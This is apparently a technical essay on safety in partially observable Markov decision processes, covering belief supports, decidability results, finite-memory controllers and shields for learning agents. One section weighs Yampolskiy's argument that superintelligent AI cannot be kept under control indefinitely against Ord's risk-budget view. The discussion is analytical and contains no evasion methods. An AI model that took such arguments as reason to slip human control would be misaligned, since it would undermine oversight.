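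The second stage is quick because it ignores observations. It also solves positive reachability on its own if the goal states replace the collected ones, because an agent that picks its actions at random has some chance of following any path in the graph. The first stage takes exponential time in the worst case. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that positive safety is EXPTIME-complete, like certain safety, so asking only for a chance of permanent safety doesn't lower the problem's complexity class.

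The coBüchi objective allows any finite number of visits to bad states. The same two stages decide positive winning for this objective if the path in the second stage may also pass through bad states. No algorithm can decide almost-sure winning for it.

### An agent that is safe and never finds out

The vehicle finds out after one turn that it is safe. The lemma doesn't require this, and Chatterjee and colleagues give a small example in which the agent never finds out. The example has four states and only one action. The paper doesn't specify the probabilities; here, every branch has probability 1/2.

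| State | What happens next | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | Moves to 1 or 2 | Quiet |
| 1 | Stays in 1 or moves to 3 | Quiet |
| 2 | Stays in 2 | Quiet |
| 3 (bad) | Stays in 3 | Alarm |

A run that moves to state 2 is safe forever, while one that moves to state 1 eventually reaches state 3 with probability one. The probability of permanent safety is therefore 1/2.

After the first step, the agent gives states 1 and 2 equal probability. Each further quiet step halves the weight of state 1, because a run in state 1 has only an even chance of staying quiet, while a run in state 2 always does. After $n$ further quiet steps, the two weights are in the ratio $2^{-n}$ to 1, so the belief in state 1 is

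$$b(1) = \frac{2^{-n}}{2^{-n}+1} = \frac{1}{2^n+1}.$$

After 10 quiet steps, this probability is about one in a thousand, and after 20 it is about one in a million, but it never reaches zero. The agent in state 2 has been safe since the first step, yet it can never be certain of that, however much evidence it gathers.

The two-stage algorithm gives the right answer here. The first stage leaves only the support {2}, and the second finds an arrow from state 0 to state 2. A simpler shortcut would wrongly predict certain failure, although the system has an even chance of never failing. The shortcut replaces the POMDP with a fully visible model whose states are the belief supports, gives every possible move between supports some fixed probability, and checks whether that model can stay safe. The model moves from {0} to {1, 2}, and from there it either stays put or moves to {3}. Because each of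 these two moves has a fixed probability, the model eventually reaches {3} with probability one.

The shortcut fails because it cannot represent growing confidence. The true probability of an alarm at the next step is half the belief in state 1, so it falls from 1/4 to 1/6, then 1/10, then 1/18, while the support stays {1, 2}. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that their example works with any positive probabilities, so the failure doesn't depend on these exact values. The lost information doesn't matter for certain safety, where any positive risk disqualifies a strategy, but for positive safety it matters whether the risk keeps recurring at full size or shrinks toward zero.

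### When repeated risks add up to certain failure

Positive winning guarantees only that the chance of success is above zero, so anyone relying on such a system also needs to know how large that chance is. Fijalkow and colleagues note that an algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability of staying safe in every POMDP. This cannot be done for reachability, because no algorithm can reliably tell a model in which the best chance of reaching the goal is above 2/3 from one in which it is below 1/3.

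A simple condition separates risks that an agent may survive forever from those it certainly won't. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the agent fails at step $t$, given that it has been safe until then, and suppose that every $r_t$ is below 1. The probability of surviving forever is the infinite product

$$(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)\cdots$$

and this is positive exactly if the sum $r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots$ is finite.

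Since $1 - r \leq e^{-r}$, the probability of surviving $T$ steps is at most $e^{-(r_1 + \dots + r_T)}$, which goes to zero if the sum of the risks grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks from some step $m$ onwards add up to less than 1/2. The probability of failing at any of those steps is at most the sum of their risks, so an agent that reaches step $m$ survives forever with probability above 1/2. The agent reaches step $m$ with positive probability because there are finitely many earlier steps and it has a positive chance of surviving each one.

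The errors need not be independent, since each $r_t$ already takes into account that the agent survived the steps before.

| Risk at step $t$ | Sum of all risks | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 at every step (independent errors) | Infinite | 37% | 0 |
| 0.001 at the first step, then 0 (wiring fault) | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1/4, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18, … (hidden chain) | About 0.63 | 50% | 50% |
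| $1/(t+1)$ | Infinite | 0.1% | 0 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | About 0.64 | 50% | 50% |

The fourth row shows that failure can be certain even when the risk falls towards zero, if it falls too slowly. But a zero in the last column can matter little in practice. With risks of $0.001/t$, the sum is still infinite, so failure is certain eventually, yet the chance of survival drops to one half only after about $10^{301}$ steps.

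By the lemma, if the agent in a finite POMDP can't reach any certainly safe state, every block of $N$ steps carries a risk of at least $\eta^N$, so the sum of the risks is infinite. The risks can shrink toward zero only because the world may already be in a state where the true risk is zero, as in the chain. For the true risk to keep shrinking without reaching zero, the world would need infinitely many states or probabilities that change over time.

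### The "perpetual safety machine"

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has made the best-known argument that repeated risk will eventually defeat any attempt to control a highly capable AI. Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, he compared controlling a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every domain, to building a perpetual motion machine. It would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a fatal mistake, however long it runs and whoever attacks it. He said that more verification work can raise its reliability to 99.9% and beyond, but never to 100%, and that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years will still run into trouble.

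The arithmetic in this example is correct if every decision carries the same risk. A billion decisions a second for a hundred years come to about $3 \times 10^{18}$. To have a 99% chance of making all of them without a failure, the system would need a risk below about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ per decision, which no test could confirm.

But the argument moves from "safety is not certain" to "failure is certain", which is a stronger claim. The vehicle with the possible wiring fault isn't certain to be safe either, yet it has a 99.9% chance of never failing. Doubt about a mathematical proof of safety is often of this kind. If there is one chance in a thousand that the proof contains an error, the error is there from the first day or not at all, so running the system for longer doesn't raise that chance. To show that failure is certain, Yampolskiy needs the further premise that the risks add up to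 infinity.

He does give reasons to believe it. A proof covers a fixed program, while the systems he has in mind keep learning and rewriting their own code. In the remark that opens *Designing for perpetual control*, he describes the problem as guaranteeing that each new version is just as safe as the last. Every version then needs its own proof and adds its own chance of error, which is closer to the case of the sensor with independent errors. He also told Fridman that defenders can keep up for a while but "you cannot do it indefinitely", because the gap in intelligence keeps widening and an attacker needs only one weakness. If he is right, the risk per year rises and the sum is certainly infinite. These are reasons for pessimism, but they are not an impossibility proof like the one physics gives against perpetual motion.

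The argument also assumes that every error is fatal. Fridman objected that getting a system to do something unintended is far from destroying humanity. Yampolskiy replied that the damage grows with a system's capabilities, and that humanity, unlike the victim of a stolen password, would not get a second chance. The disagreement matters because only fatal errors add to the total risk of catastrophe. If people can notice most errors and repair the damage, that total can stay finite even if the system makes mistakes forever.

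Yampolskiy's figure for the chance of extinction, more than 99%, does not help to estimate that total. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that he uses the number to express his view that controlled superintelligence is impossible, and that its nines do not correspond to any measured property of a model.

The philosopher Toby Ord calls for a "risk budget" over humanity's entire future, which amounts to keeping the sum of existential risks (risks of permanently destroying humanity's potential) finite. *what is existential security* quotes the relevant passages from his 2020 book *The Precipice*. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If each century's risk were instead a tenth lower than the one before (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks would add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be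 about 90.46%.

Ord thinks this is feasible because some measures, such as better institutions, lower the risk in many later centuries at once, and because the stock of new dangerous technologies may run out. Yampolskiy expects the opposite because he thinks AI systems keep becoming more capable and so keep bringing new dangers. Neither derives his trend from a model of how the risks arise. Ord's example proves only that permanent survival is possible even if every century carries some risk.

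The future also doesn't have to be infinite. The same post calculates that a constant risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1% over a trillion years. For any fixed lifetime, a small enough constant risk keeps the total risk acceptably low.

### Do the failure rates of AI agents fall?

Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provide some evidence on how the failure rates of present AI agents change with task length. METR gives the models software and research tasks and records how long each task takes a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time explained the results well. Under this model, as with the vehicle whose errors are independent, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task.

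Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the probability of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-(\lambda t)^k}.$$

The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, with recent ones between about 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. This convinced Ord, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he withdrew his earlier hypothesis. If an agent succeeds half the time on one task, then on a task ten times as long it would succeed about 0.1% of the time with a constant failure rate, and about 6% with $k = 0.6$.

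This decline is still too slow to keep the accumulated risk finite. That risk is $(\lambda t)^k$, which grows without limit for every positive $k$, including the human value. The fit doesn't show that the agents are bound to fail eventually, because the shape of the curve guarantees that result whatever the data. The curve that METR uses fits about equally well and also falls to zero by construction, so fitting either curve could not reveal a group of runs that would never fail. The two curves also give different estimates at high reliability. According to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's.

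The failure rate can also fall without the agent becoming more reliable as it works. In the hidden chain, a run in state 1 faces the same risk at every step and a run in state 2 faces none. The average risk among surviving runs falls because the runs in state 1 gradually fail. METR's results could contain a similar mixture of tasks an agent can do and tasks it can't. Hamilton also warns that longer tasks tend to be harder, so the data do not separate the effect of time from that of difficulty. A failed programming task is rarely a catastrophe, so even a well-measured trend would be weak evidence about the risks that concern Yampolskiy.

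The same argument applies to Yampolskiy's own remedy. He told The Great Simplification that a pause is not enough and that the world needs a permanent ban on general superintelligence. If such a ban had a constant, nonzero chance of being broken each year, someone would eventually break it with probability one. Yampolskiy also told Fridman that regulation will stop working if the necessary computing power ever fits on a desktop. A ban may still be much safer than building the technology, but showing that requires comparing the two risks over some period, and the perpetual motion analogy does not give the size of either.

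## A vehicle that may stop and look again: safety combined with a task

The steering vehicle whose sensor is wrong 0.1% of the time can be certain of staying on the road if it can stop, but it must then stay parked for good. Suppose it must also complete 1,000 moves. Each move is a turn towards the line, which again leaves the vehicle on either side with probability 1/2. Between moves it can stand still for any number of steps, getting a new reading at each one, and the errors are independent.

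This is a reach-avoid objective. The state now records the vehicle's side and the number of moves it has completed. The vehicle reaches the goal when it completes its last move. It can count its moves, so its side is the only thing it doesn't know.

### Waiting for a lead

The side doesn't change while the vehicle stands still, so its readings add up. Suppose both sides are equally likely at first, and the vehicle then receives $l$ readings of "left" and $r$ readings of "right". By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is on the left are

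$$\frac{0.999^{\,l}\;0.001^{\,r}}{0.001^{\,l}\;0.999^{\,r}} = 999^{\,l-r}.$$

Only the difference between the two counts matters. If the vehicle waits until one reading leads the other by $d$ and then trusts the majority, it is wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+999^{d}}.$$

| Required lead | Average readings per move | Risk per move | Risk over 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
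| 2 | 2.004 | 1 in 998,002 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3.006 | 1 in 997 million | One in a million |

With a required lead of 1, the vehicle follows each reading immediately, as it would have to if it could not stop. Each further reading in the lead divides the risk by about a thousand, so the vehicle can keep the total risk below any chosen margin above zero by requiring a large enough lead, which makes the task limit-sure winning.

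The vehicle cannot win almost surely. If it ever moves, it does so after finitely many readings, and the same readings could have come from the other side of the line. It can avoid all risk only by never moving, and then it never starts the task. It can bring the risk as close to zero as it likes, but only by waiting longer. This differs from safety alone, where either some strategy has no risk or every strategy has at least a fixed minimum risk. A deadline would bring back a minimum risk, because it leaves only finitely many plans to choose from.

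*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) uses two card games that show the same contrast to test software that searches for strategies. In the first, a card is missing from a small deck. The agent draws cards one at a time, returning each to the deck, and must name the missing card. In the second, the deck contains one card twice, and the agent must name the duplicate. An agent with unlimited draws can win the first game almost surely, because once it has seen every card but one, it knows the answer. In the second game, any sequence of draws is possible whichever card is the duplicate. The agent can only name the card it has drawn most often, and its probability of being right approaches one as it draws more but never reaches it. With five kinds of card and at most ten steps, the model checker Storm found strategies that win the first game with probability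 0.85 and the second with probability 0.51.

The vehicle's risk is tiny only if its sensor errors are independent. Suppose that at one stop in 10,000, glare from the sun reverses every reading until the vehicle moves on. Waiting longer at such a stop only makes the vehicle more confident of the wrong side. Over 1,000 moves, the risk stays near 10%, however large a lead the vehicle requires. Adding the glare to the state restores the Markov assumptions, but the task is then no longer limit-sure winning, because the best strategy succeeds only about 90% of the time.

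### Moving forever

Now suppose the vehicle must keep making moves forever without leaving the road. If it always requires the same lead, it faces the same risk at every move, so the risks add up to infinity and it leaves the road with probability one. To have a chance of staying on the road forever, it has to require a larger lead as time goes on.

The vehicle might use a lead of 2 for the first 1,000 moves, 3 for the next 100,000, 4 for the next 10 million, and so on, with each stage a hundred times longer than the last. The risk is about 0.1% in the first stage, 0.01% in the second and 0.001% in the third. The total risk over all stages is about 0.11%, so the vehicle keeps moving forever with probability 99.89%. The lead grows slowly and is only 5 at the billionth move. Starting with a larger lead can bring the total risk as close to zero as desired.

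No finite-memory controller can do this. If such a controller can move again from the memory state it is in after a move, some finite series of readings will make it do so, and that series is possible whichever side the vehicle is on. The next move from each such state is therefore fatal with positive probability. Because there are finitely many memory states, these probabilities have a smallest value, and the vehicle faces at least that risk at every further move. With probability one, it eventually either stops moving or leaves the road. The growing lead avoids this only because the vehicle counts its moves with no upper limit.

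This limitation hardly matters for a real machine. A 64-bit counter can count more than $10^{19}$ moves, and the vehicle's total risk over all of them is about 0.11%.

Belly and colleagues give a similar example in which mistakes are not fatal. The agent plays an endless series of rounds and must eventually place a bet in each. In round $n$ it waits until it has received the same signal $n$ times in a row, after which its bet fails with probability $1/2^n$. These probabilities have a finite sum of 1, so with probability 1 only finitely many bets fail. The agent therefore wins almost surely if its objective is to place infinitely many successful bets and only finitely many bad ones. A finite-memory strategy cannot achieve this because there is a limit to how long it can wait, so its bets keep failing.

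### Which questions an algorithm can answer

Moving forever is a Büchi objective, which requires a run to visit certain states infinitely often. Parity objectives are more general and include all the objectives discussed so far. The modeller gives each state a number, and a run succeeds if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. In *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee and colleagues collect the known results on how hard it is to decide whether an agent is winning, fill in the missing ones, and work out how much memory a winning agent may need.

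| Objective | Positive winning | Memory | Almost-sure winning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | NLOGSPACE-complete | None, if the agent randomises | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential |
| Safety | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential |
| Büchi | Undecidable | No bound | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential |
| coBüchi | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential | Undecidable | No bound |
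| Parity | Undecidable | No bound | Undecidable | No bound |

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every model. An algorithm may still answer it for many particular models.

The deletion of unsafe supports accounts for both safety entries, and the search for a path in a graph accounts for positive reachability.

Almost-sure reachability is the entry that covers the vehicle's 1,000 moves, since a vehicle that has left the road can no longer reach the goal. An algorithm can decide it by adding a test for progress to the deletion of unsafe supports:

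1. Run the deletion algorithm. At each support that remains, allow only the actions that cannot lead off the list.
2. For each remaining support and each state in it, look for a path to the goal that uses only allowed actions. If even one state has no such path, delete the support.
3. Repeat both steps on the shortened list until nothing changes.

An agent whose support is on the final list can pick at random among the allowed actions and never be in danger. From every state, it has at least a fixed positive chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, so it reaches the goal with probability one.

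With the 0.1% sensor, stopping is the only allowed action at {L, R}. Since stopping never completes a move, the algorithm deletes this support, and the vehicle has no almost-sure strategy. With the sensor that reads "unclear" 20% of the time and is otherwise right, stopping can lead to {L} or {R}, where the vehicle can safely move on. The vehicle completes the 1,000 moves almost surely, using an average of 1.25 readings per move.

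The vehicle that moves forever with probability 99.89% is positively winning for a Büchi objective. Whether an agent can win positively for such an objective is undecidable in general. Almost-sure winning is decidable because the agent only has to be able to reach the required states again and again without risk, and supports are enough to check this. For positive winning, the agent may take infinitely many risks as long as they shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and supports don't record how fast a risk shrinks.

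The coBüchi objective requires a run to be safe from some time on. One might require this of an agent that learns by trial and error, which may make mistakes at first but must eventually stop. An algorithm can decide whether the agent can stop with positive probability, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether it can stop almost surely, because its mistakes may continue with shrinking probability, as in the game with the growing waits.

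The question becomes decidable if controllers are restricted to finite memory. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that deciding almost-sure or positive winning is then EXPTIME-complete for parity objectives. They argue that this is the relevant question in practice, since any controller that engineers can build has finite memory. But the restriction can change the answer, as it does from yes to no for the agent with the growing waits.

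### Why no algorithm can decide limit-sure winning

Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger's table does not cover limit-sure winning, which is undecidable for reachability. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. A probabilistic automaton reads a word letter by letter. After each letter it changes its state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter and on its present state. It accepts the word if it ends in one of its accepting states. The value 1 problem asks whether an automaton accepts some words with probability arbitrarily close to one. Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm solves this problem, as Fijalkow (2014) recounts in *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?*

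Any such automaton can be turned into a task for an agent:

- The automaton's states become the hidden states of a POMDP, and its letters become actions with the same transition probabilities.
- The agent receives no useful observations.
- An additional action, "stop", leads to the goal from an accepting state and to a trap from any other state.

The agent can only choose a sequence of letters and a time to stop. If it picks the word $w$ and then stops, it reaches the goal with exactly the probability that the automaton accepts $w$. Random choices do not help, because they only average these probabilities over several words. So the agent is limit-sure winning exactly if the automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to one. An algorithm that decided limit-sure winning would therefore also solve the value 1 problem. For example, the agent that waits for a hidden change before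 it commits chooses a word of $n$ waits, which the automaton accepts with probability $1 - (1/2)^n$.

Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011), in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata*, prove that the problem remains undecidable even for automata with a single random transition. It also remains undecidable when the agent is limited to finite memory, because every word is finite and an agent needs only finite memory to carry it out. But Asadi and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-complete if the number of memory states is fixed in advance.

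Deciding whether an agent can reach a given probability of success is no easier, even when the two possibilities are far apart. Suppose we know that either some strategy completes the task with probability at least 99.9%, or every strategy has at most a 0.1% chance. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can always tell which is true.

Fijalkow and colleagues give an algorithm that can still approximate the probability for models in which an agent that knows its state never loses track of it. A task with a single move meets this condition, because the vehicle's side doesn't change while it takes readings, but a task with two or more moves doesn't, because each move leaves the vehicle unsure of its side again.

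### Checking a controller that already exists

Checking a strategy is much easier than deciding whether a good one exists. Once an engineer has chosen a finite-memory controller, the agent makes no further decisions. The world and the controller together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. A computer can then find the chance of ever reaching a bad state in polynomial time by solving a system of linear equations.

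The vehicle that waits for a lead of 2 is a small example. Between moves its controller needs to remember only whether the readings are level or one side is ahead by one. Let $f_0$ be the probability that its next move is fatal when the readings are level. Let $f_1$ be the same probability when the true side is ahead by one, and $f_{-1}$ when the wrong side is. Then

$$f_0 = 0.999 f_1 + 0.001 f_{-1}, \qquad f_1 = 0.001 f_0, \qquad f_{-1} = 0.001 + 0.999 f_0.$$

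The solution is $f_0 = 1/998{,}002$, the same as in the table of leads.

Searching only among finite-memory controllers loses little when the aim is safety above a given level. Chakraborty and colleagues state that if some strategy keeps an agent safe with probability above a threshold $\alpha$, some finite-memory controller does so too. Their proof uses the lemma that a run that stays safe forever reaches a certainly safe belief with probability one. The hidden chain, in which an agent can be safe without ever finding out, is a counterexample to this lemma. The lemma's proof omits the case in which the belief in a dangerous state shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

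The theorem is still true, and we can repair its proof using the minimum risk for pure safety. Suppose a strategy $\sigma$ is safe forever with probability $v > \alpha$ in a model with $n$ states, and let $\eta$ again be the smallest positive probability in the model.

1. On runs that stay safe forever, the probability of permanent safety, given the history so far, tends to one. This is a standard result called Lévy's zero-one law. So there is a time $T$ at which, with probability close to $v$, the agent has a history that leaves $\sigma$ with a remaining risk below some tiny $\delta$.
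2. After such a history, drop every state to which the belief gives a probability below a small number $\theta$. The states that are left form a certainly safe support. If they did not, every way of continuing would carry a risk of at least $\theta\,\eta^{2^n}$, which is impossible if $\delta$ is smaller than that.
3. The controller follows $\sigma$ until time $T$ and then switches to the certainly safe strategy for the states that are left. After the switch, it can fail only if the true state is one of those it dropped, which has probability at most $n\theta$.

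The controller needs to store at most $T$ steps of history and, after that, a belief support, so its memory is finite. Since $v$ is strictly above $\alpha$, we can choose $\theta$ and $T$ so that the controller's chance of staying safe is also above $\alpha$.

A theorem with a different proof gives the same conclusion. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) shows that finite-memory strategies can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable long-run average reward. If an agent earns 1 at every safe step and 0 forever after it enters a bad state, its average reward is 1 on a safe run and 0 on any other, so its expected average is its probability of staying safe. The theorem doesn't conflict with the need for unlimited memory when the vehicle has to move forever. If the vehicle earned a reward only when it moved, it would spend a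 shrinking share of its time moving as its required lead grew, and its long-run average would be zero, the same as that of a vehicle that had left the road.

Because finite memory is sufficient, an algorithm can also approximate the best chance of staying safe. It can check every finite-memory controller in turn, which gives lower bounds that rise towards the true value. It can also calculate the best chance of staying safe for 1 step, 2 steps, 3 steps and so on, which gives upper bounds that fall towards the same value. It stops when the two bounds are close enough. For reachability, the best chance of success within a given number of steps gives rising lower bounds, but there is no general way to calculate matching upper bounds.

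Even for safety, no algorithm can always decide whether the best chance of staying safe is above an exact threshold such as 90%. If the true value is exactly 90%, the two bounds may keep getting closer to it without the algorithm ever reaching an answer. For an engineer, knowing that the value is between 89.999% and 90.001% is usually enough.

Finding a good controller can still take a long time in practice. Chakraborty and colleagues use a planner that simulates possible futures to suggest actions, and a learning algorithm that turns these suggestions into a finite-memory controller. Storm then checks the controller and, if it is not safe enough, returns a set of failing runs that the learning algorithm uses to correct it. In one test, a robot that could not tell most cells of a hallway apart had to go right 50 times and then down. Their method found a controller with 53 memory states in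 139 seconds, whereas Paynt, a tool that tries controllers of increasing size, found none in ten minutes. Paynt did better on 20-by-20 grids with hidden holes and a required safety of 50%. It solved four of the five grids with controllers that needed no memory, while the new method failed on all five.

### Sensors that sometimes reveal the exact state

Suppose the vehicle's sensor also gives an unmistakable position fix in 1% of its readings, while the other 99% are as unreliable as before. The vehicle can stand still until it receives a fix and then turn towards the line without risk. A fix eventually arrives with probability one, so the vehicle now has an almost-sure winning strategy for the task of 1,000 moves. It waits for about 100 readings per move, or 100,000 in all. It can also keep moving forever, and needs no memory to do so.

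Waiting for a fix takes many more readings than waiting for a lead of 3, which would let the vehicle finish after about 3,000 readings with a total risk of one in a million. Which strategy is safer in practice depends on which assumptions hold. Waiting for a fix still works if glare reverses all the ordinary readings at a stop, but waiting for a lead does not. However, success with probability one is guaranteed only if a fix is never wrong. If one fix in 10,000 were wrong, the vehicle would have about a 10% chance of leaving the road during the 1,000 moves.

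The vehicle with the position fix is what Belly and colleagues call a strongly revealing POMDP, where every transition has some chance of revealing the new state exactly. In such models, supports contain enough information to make almost-sure winning decidable for every parity objective, including the objective that a learner eventually stops making mistakes. *Revealing POMDPs* also shows that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of success in exponential time. Some strategy always achieves this probability exactly, so limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide.

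The signals have to come at the right moments. Belly and colleagues call a model weakly revealing if the agent learns its exact state infinitely often with probability one, whatever it does. The game with the growing waits is weakly revealing because the agent knows when each new round begins, but the agent never learns its exact state before it has to bet. For weakly revealing models, almost-sure winning is decidable for Büchi and coBüchi objectives but undecidable for parity objectives in general, including those that combine infinitely many successful bets with only finitely many bad ones.

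Strongly revealing models can also help with sensors that never reveal the state. Belly and colleagues suggest adding a small chance of an exact signal to every transition of the original model. The agent can ignore these signals, so it can still do everything it could do before. If it has no almost-sure strategy in the new model, it therefore has none in the original. This test rules out an almost-sure strategy for a vehicle that cannot stop, because the vehicle has to steer even after readings without an exact signal and so cannot be certain of staying on the road. Checking the fully visible model would not have shown this, because a vehicle that always sees its side is perfectly safe. The test is inconclusive for the vehicle that can stop, which can complete its task almost surely with occasional exact signals but not with the 0.1% sensor alone.

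## Learning agents in grid worlds: blocking every action that might be unsafe

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that led to higher rewards. Without protection, it has to crash before it can learn to avoid crashing. A shield prevents this by removing dangerous actions from the agent's choices before it picks one, so safety no longer depends on what the agent has learned.

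Carr and colleagues combined such a shield with learning agents that see only part of their world. They tested it in six simulated grids, where the agent moves from cell to cell.

| Environment | Task | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Leave a maze of traps, with an uncertain starting cell and moves of uncertain length | 37 | 2 s |
| Refuel | Drive to the opposite corner without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | 270 | 6 s |
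| Rocks | Find and deliver a valuable rock without picking up a dangerous one | 331 | 19 s |
| Evade | Get to a door before a faster robot catches the agent | 4,232 | 142 s |
| Intercept | Catch a robot before it leaves through one of two exits | 4,705 | 116 s |
| Avoid | Reach the opposite corner without meeting robots on patrol | 5,976 | 167 s |

### How the shield works

Before learning starts, a program computes a winning region for the environment's reach-avoid objective. While the agent runs, the shield repeats four steps:

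1. Update the belief support using the last action and the new observation.
2. For each action available to the agent, work out every support that could follow, one for each possible observation.
3. Allow the action only if all of these supports are in the winning region.
4. Let the agent choose among the allowed actions.

In one run of Evade, the agent had lost sight of the robot, and the support contained many possible positions for it. The shield blocked moves to the south and east. The agent used its turn to scan the whole grid instead, which reduced the number of possible positions.

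An unshielded agent weighs risk against reward. In one Obstacle run, an agent trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each action, valued a move south at about 784 points and the next best move at 733. Moving south was much better from some of the cells where the agent might have been, but risked a collision from others. The agent went south twice, hit a trap and lost 1,000 points. A shield would have blocked the dangerous move, however high its average value.

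### Finding the winning region with a solver

The deletion algorithm starts with every support and removes those that fail, which takes too long if there are billions of them. Junges and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They start from the goal and add supports as they find strategies that win from them. To find the strategies they use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a long list of logical conditions true. The conditions describe a strategy without memory, which chooses its actions from the latest observation alone:

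- The strategy has at least one action for every observation.
- It never reaches a bad state, whatever happens after each of its actions.
- Every state it can reach has a number, and at least one possible next state has a lower number. Following the falling numbers leads to the goal.

From many supports, the agent needs a strategy with memory. Junges and colleagues give the example of a small maze in which three passages lead south from a corridor. The middle passage ends at the goal and the outer two end at traps, but all three look the same halfway down. An agent that knows it is in an outer passage has to go north. When it is later halfway down the middle passage, it has to go south, although it sees the same thing as before.

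To handle such cases, the program first finds a strategy that wins from the two ends of the corridor. It then adds a shortcut to the model, an action that stands for "follow the strategy already found". This action leads to the goal from any state where that strategy wins and to a trap from any other state. The outer passages now need no memory either, because the agent can go north and take the shortcut. The program repeats this until the solver finds no new supports.

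Every support that the program adds is winning, but it may miss some, and the shield may then block safe actions. Junges and colleagues report that it missed none in their tests, but the exhaustive method they used for comparison finished on only three of the twelve models.

On a single laptop core with a 15-minute limit, the program handled a version of Avoid with 13,021 states in 745 seconds. A version of Rocks with only 816 states took about as long because it has about $7.7 \times 10^{25}$ supports.

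### What the guarantee needs

The shield requires a model with the right states, observations and starting states, but the model doesn't have to include probabilities. The transition information required depends on the objective.

For pure avoidance, the model has to over-approximate the world. If $P$ stands for the true transition probabilities and $P'$ for those in the model, then for all states $s, s'$ and actions $a$,

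$$P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P'(s' \mid s,a) > 0.$$

Every transition that can happen in the world must therefore be in the model. Carr and colleagues define the condition this way, but the sentence that introduces their theorem states the reverse, that every transition in the model must exist in the world. The reversed condition is too weak, because a model that left out every slip into a trap would satisfy it, and a shield built from that model would allow actions that can make the agent slip into a trap.

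Extra transitions in the model can only add states to the support that the shield tracks, so the shield may block more actions but does not become less safe. If the model includes enough dangers that don't exist in the real environment, the winning region may be empty.

For a reach-avoid objective, the model must match the real environment exactly. If a door sometimes opens in the model but is permanently locked in reality, the agent remains safe but may wait there forever.

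The agent must also keep trying every allowed action, since a shield can't stop it from walking back and forth between two safe cells. Junges and colleagues call an agent fair if, at every support that recurs infinitely often, it takes every allowed action infinitely often. They state that a fair agent using the shield reaches its goal with probability one.

This definition is slightly too weak. For example, a door might have two buttons, only one of which works at any given step. The working button opens the door half the time, and the buttons swap roles after every step. The agent doesn't know which one works first. If it alternates between them, it is fair by this definition, yet with probability one half it presses the wrong button every time. Carr and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every allowed action to recur in every *state* that recurs. An agent that cannot see the state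 can meet this requirement by choosing at random, always giving each allowed action at least some fixed positive probability. A trained agent that always picks its highest-rated action does not choose this way.

The shield must also track the whole support. In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) combine shields with a planner that represents its belief by a random sample of states, and they warn that the sample can overlook unsafe states. If the belief gives the true state a probability of 0.1%, 1,000 independent draws will all miss it about 37% of the time.

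### Learning with and without the shield

Carr and colleagues tested five learning algorithms. Their main results are for REINFORCE, which at the end of each episode makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. They trained it for 5,000 episodes in each environment. The table gives the number of episodes in which the agent broke the safety requirement, averaged over the six environments.

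| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent behaved unsafely in 63% of its training episodes, and training did not eliminate this behavior. The shielded agent had no unsafe episodes, which follows from the theorem because the shield and the simulator used the same model. This result confirms that the program works, but it does not show that an engineer could write an equally accurate model of a real building or road.

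The shield also sped up learning. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The only large reward is at the exit, so the shielded agent has far more successes to learn from. In Avoid, an agent without a shield learned to stay in a corner that the patrols never visit. It scored −100 points per episode, while the best strategy scores 991.

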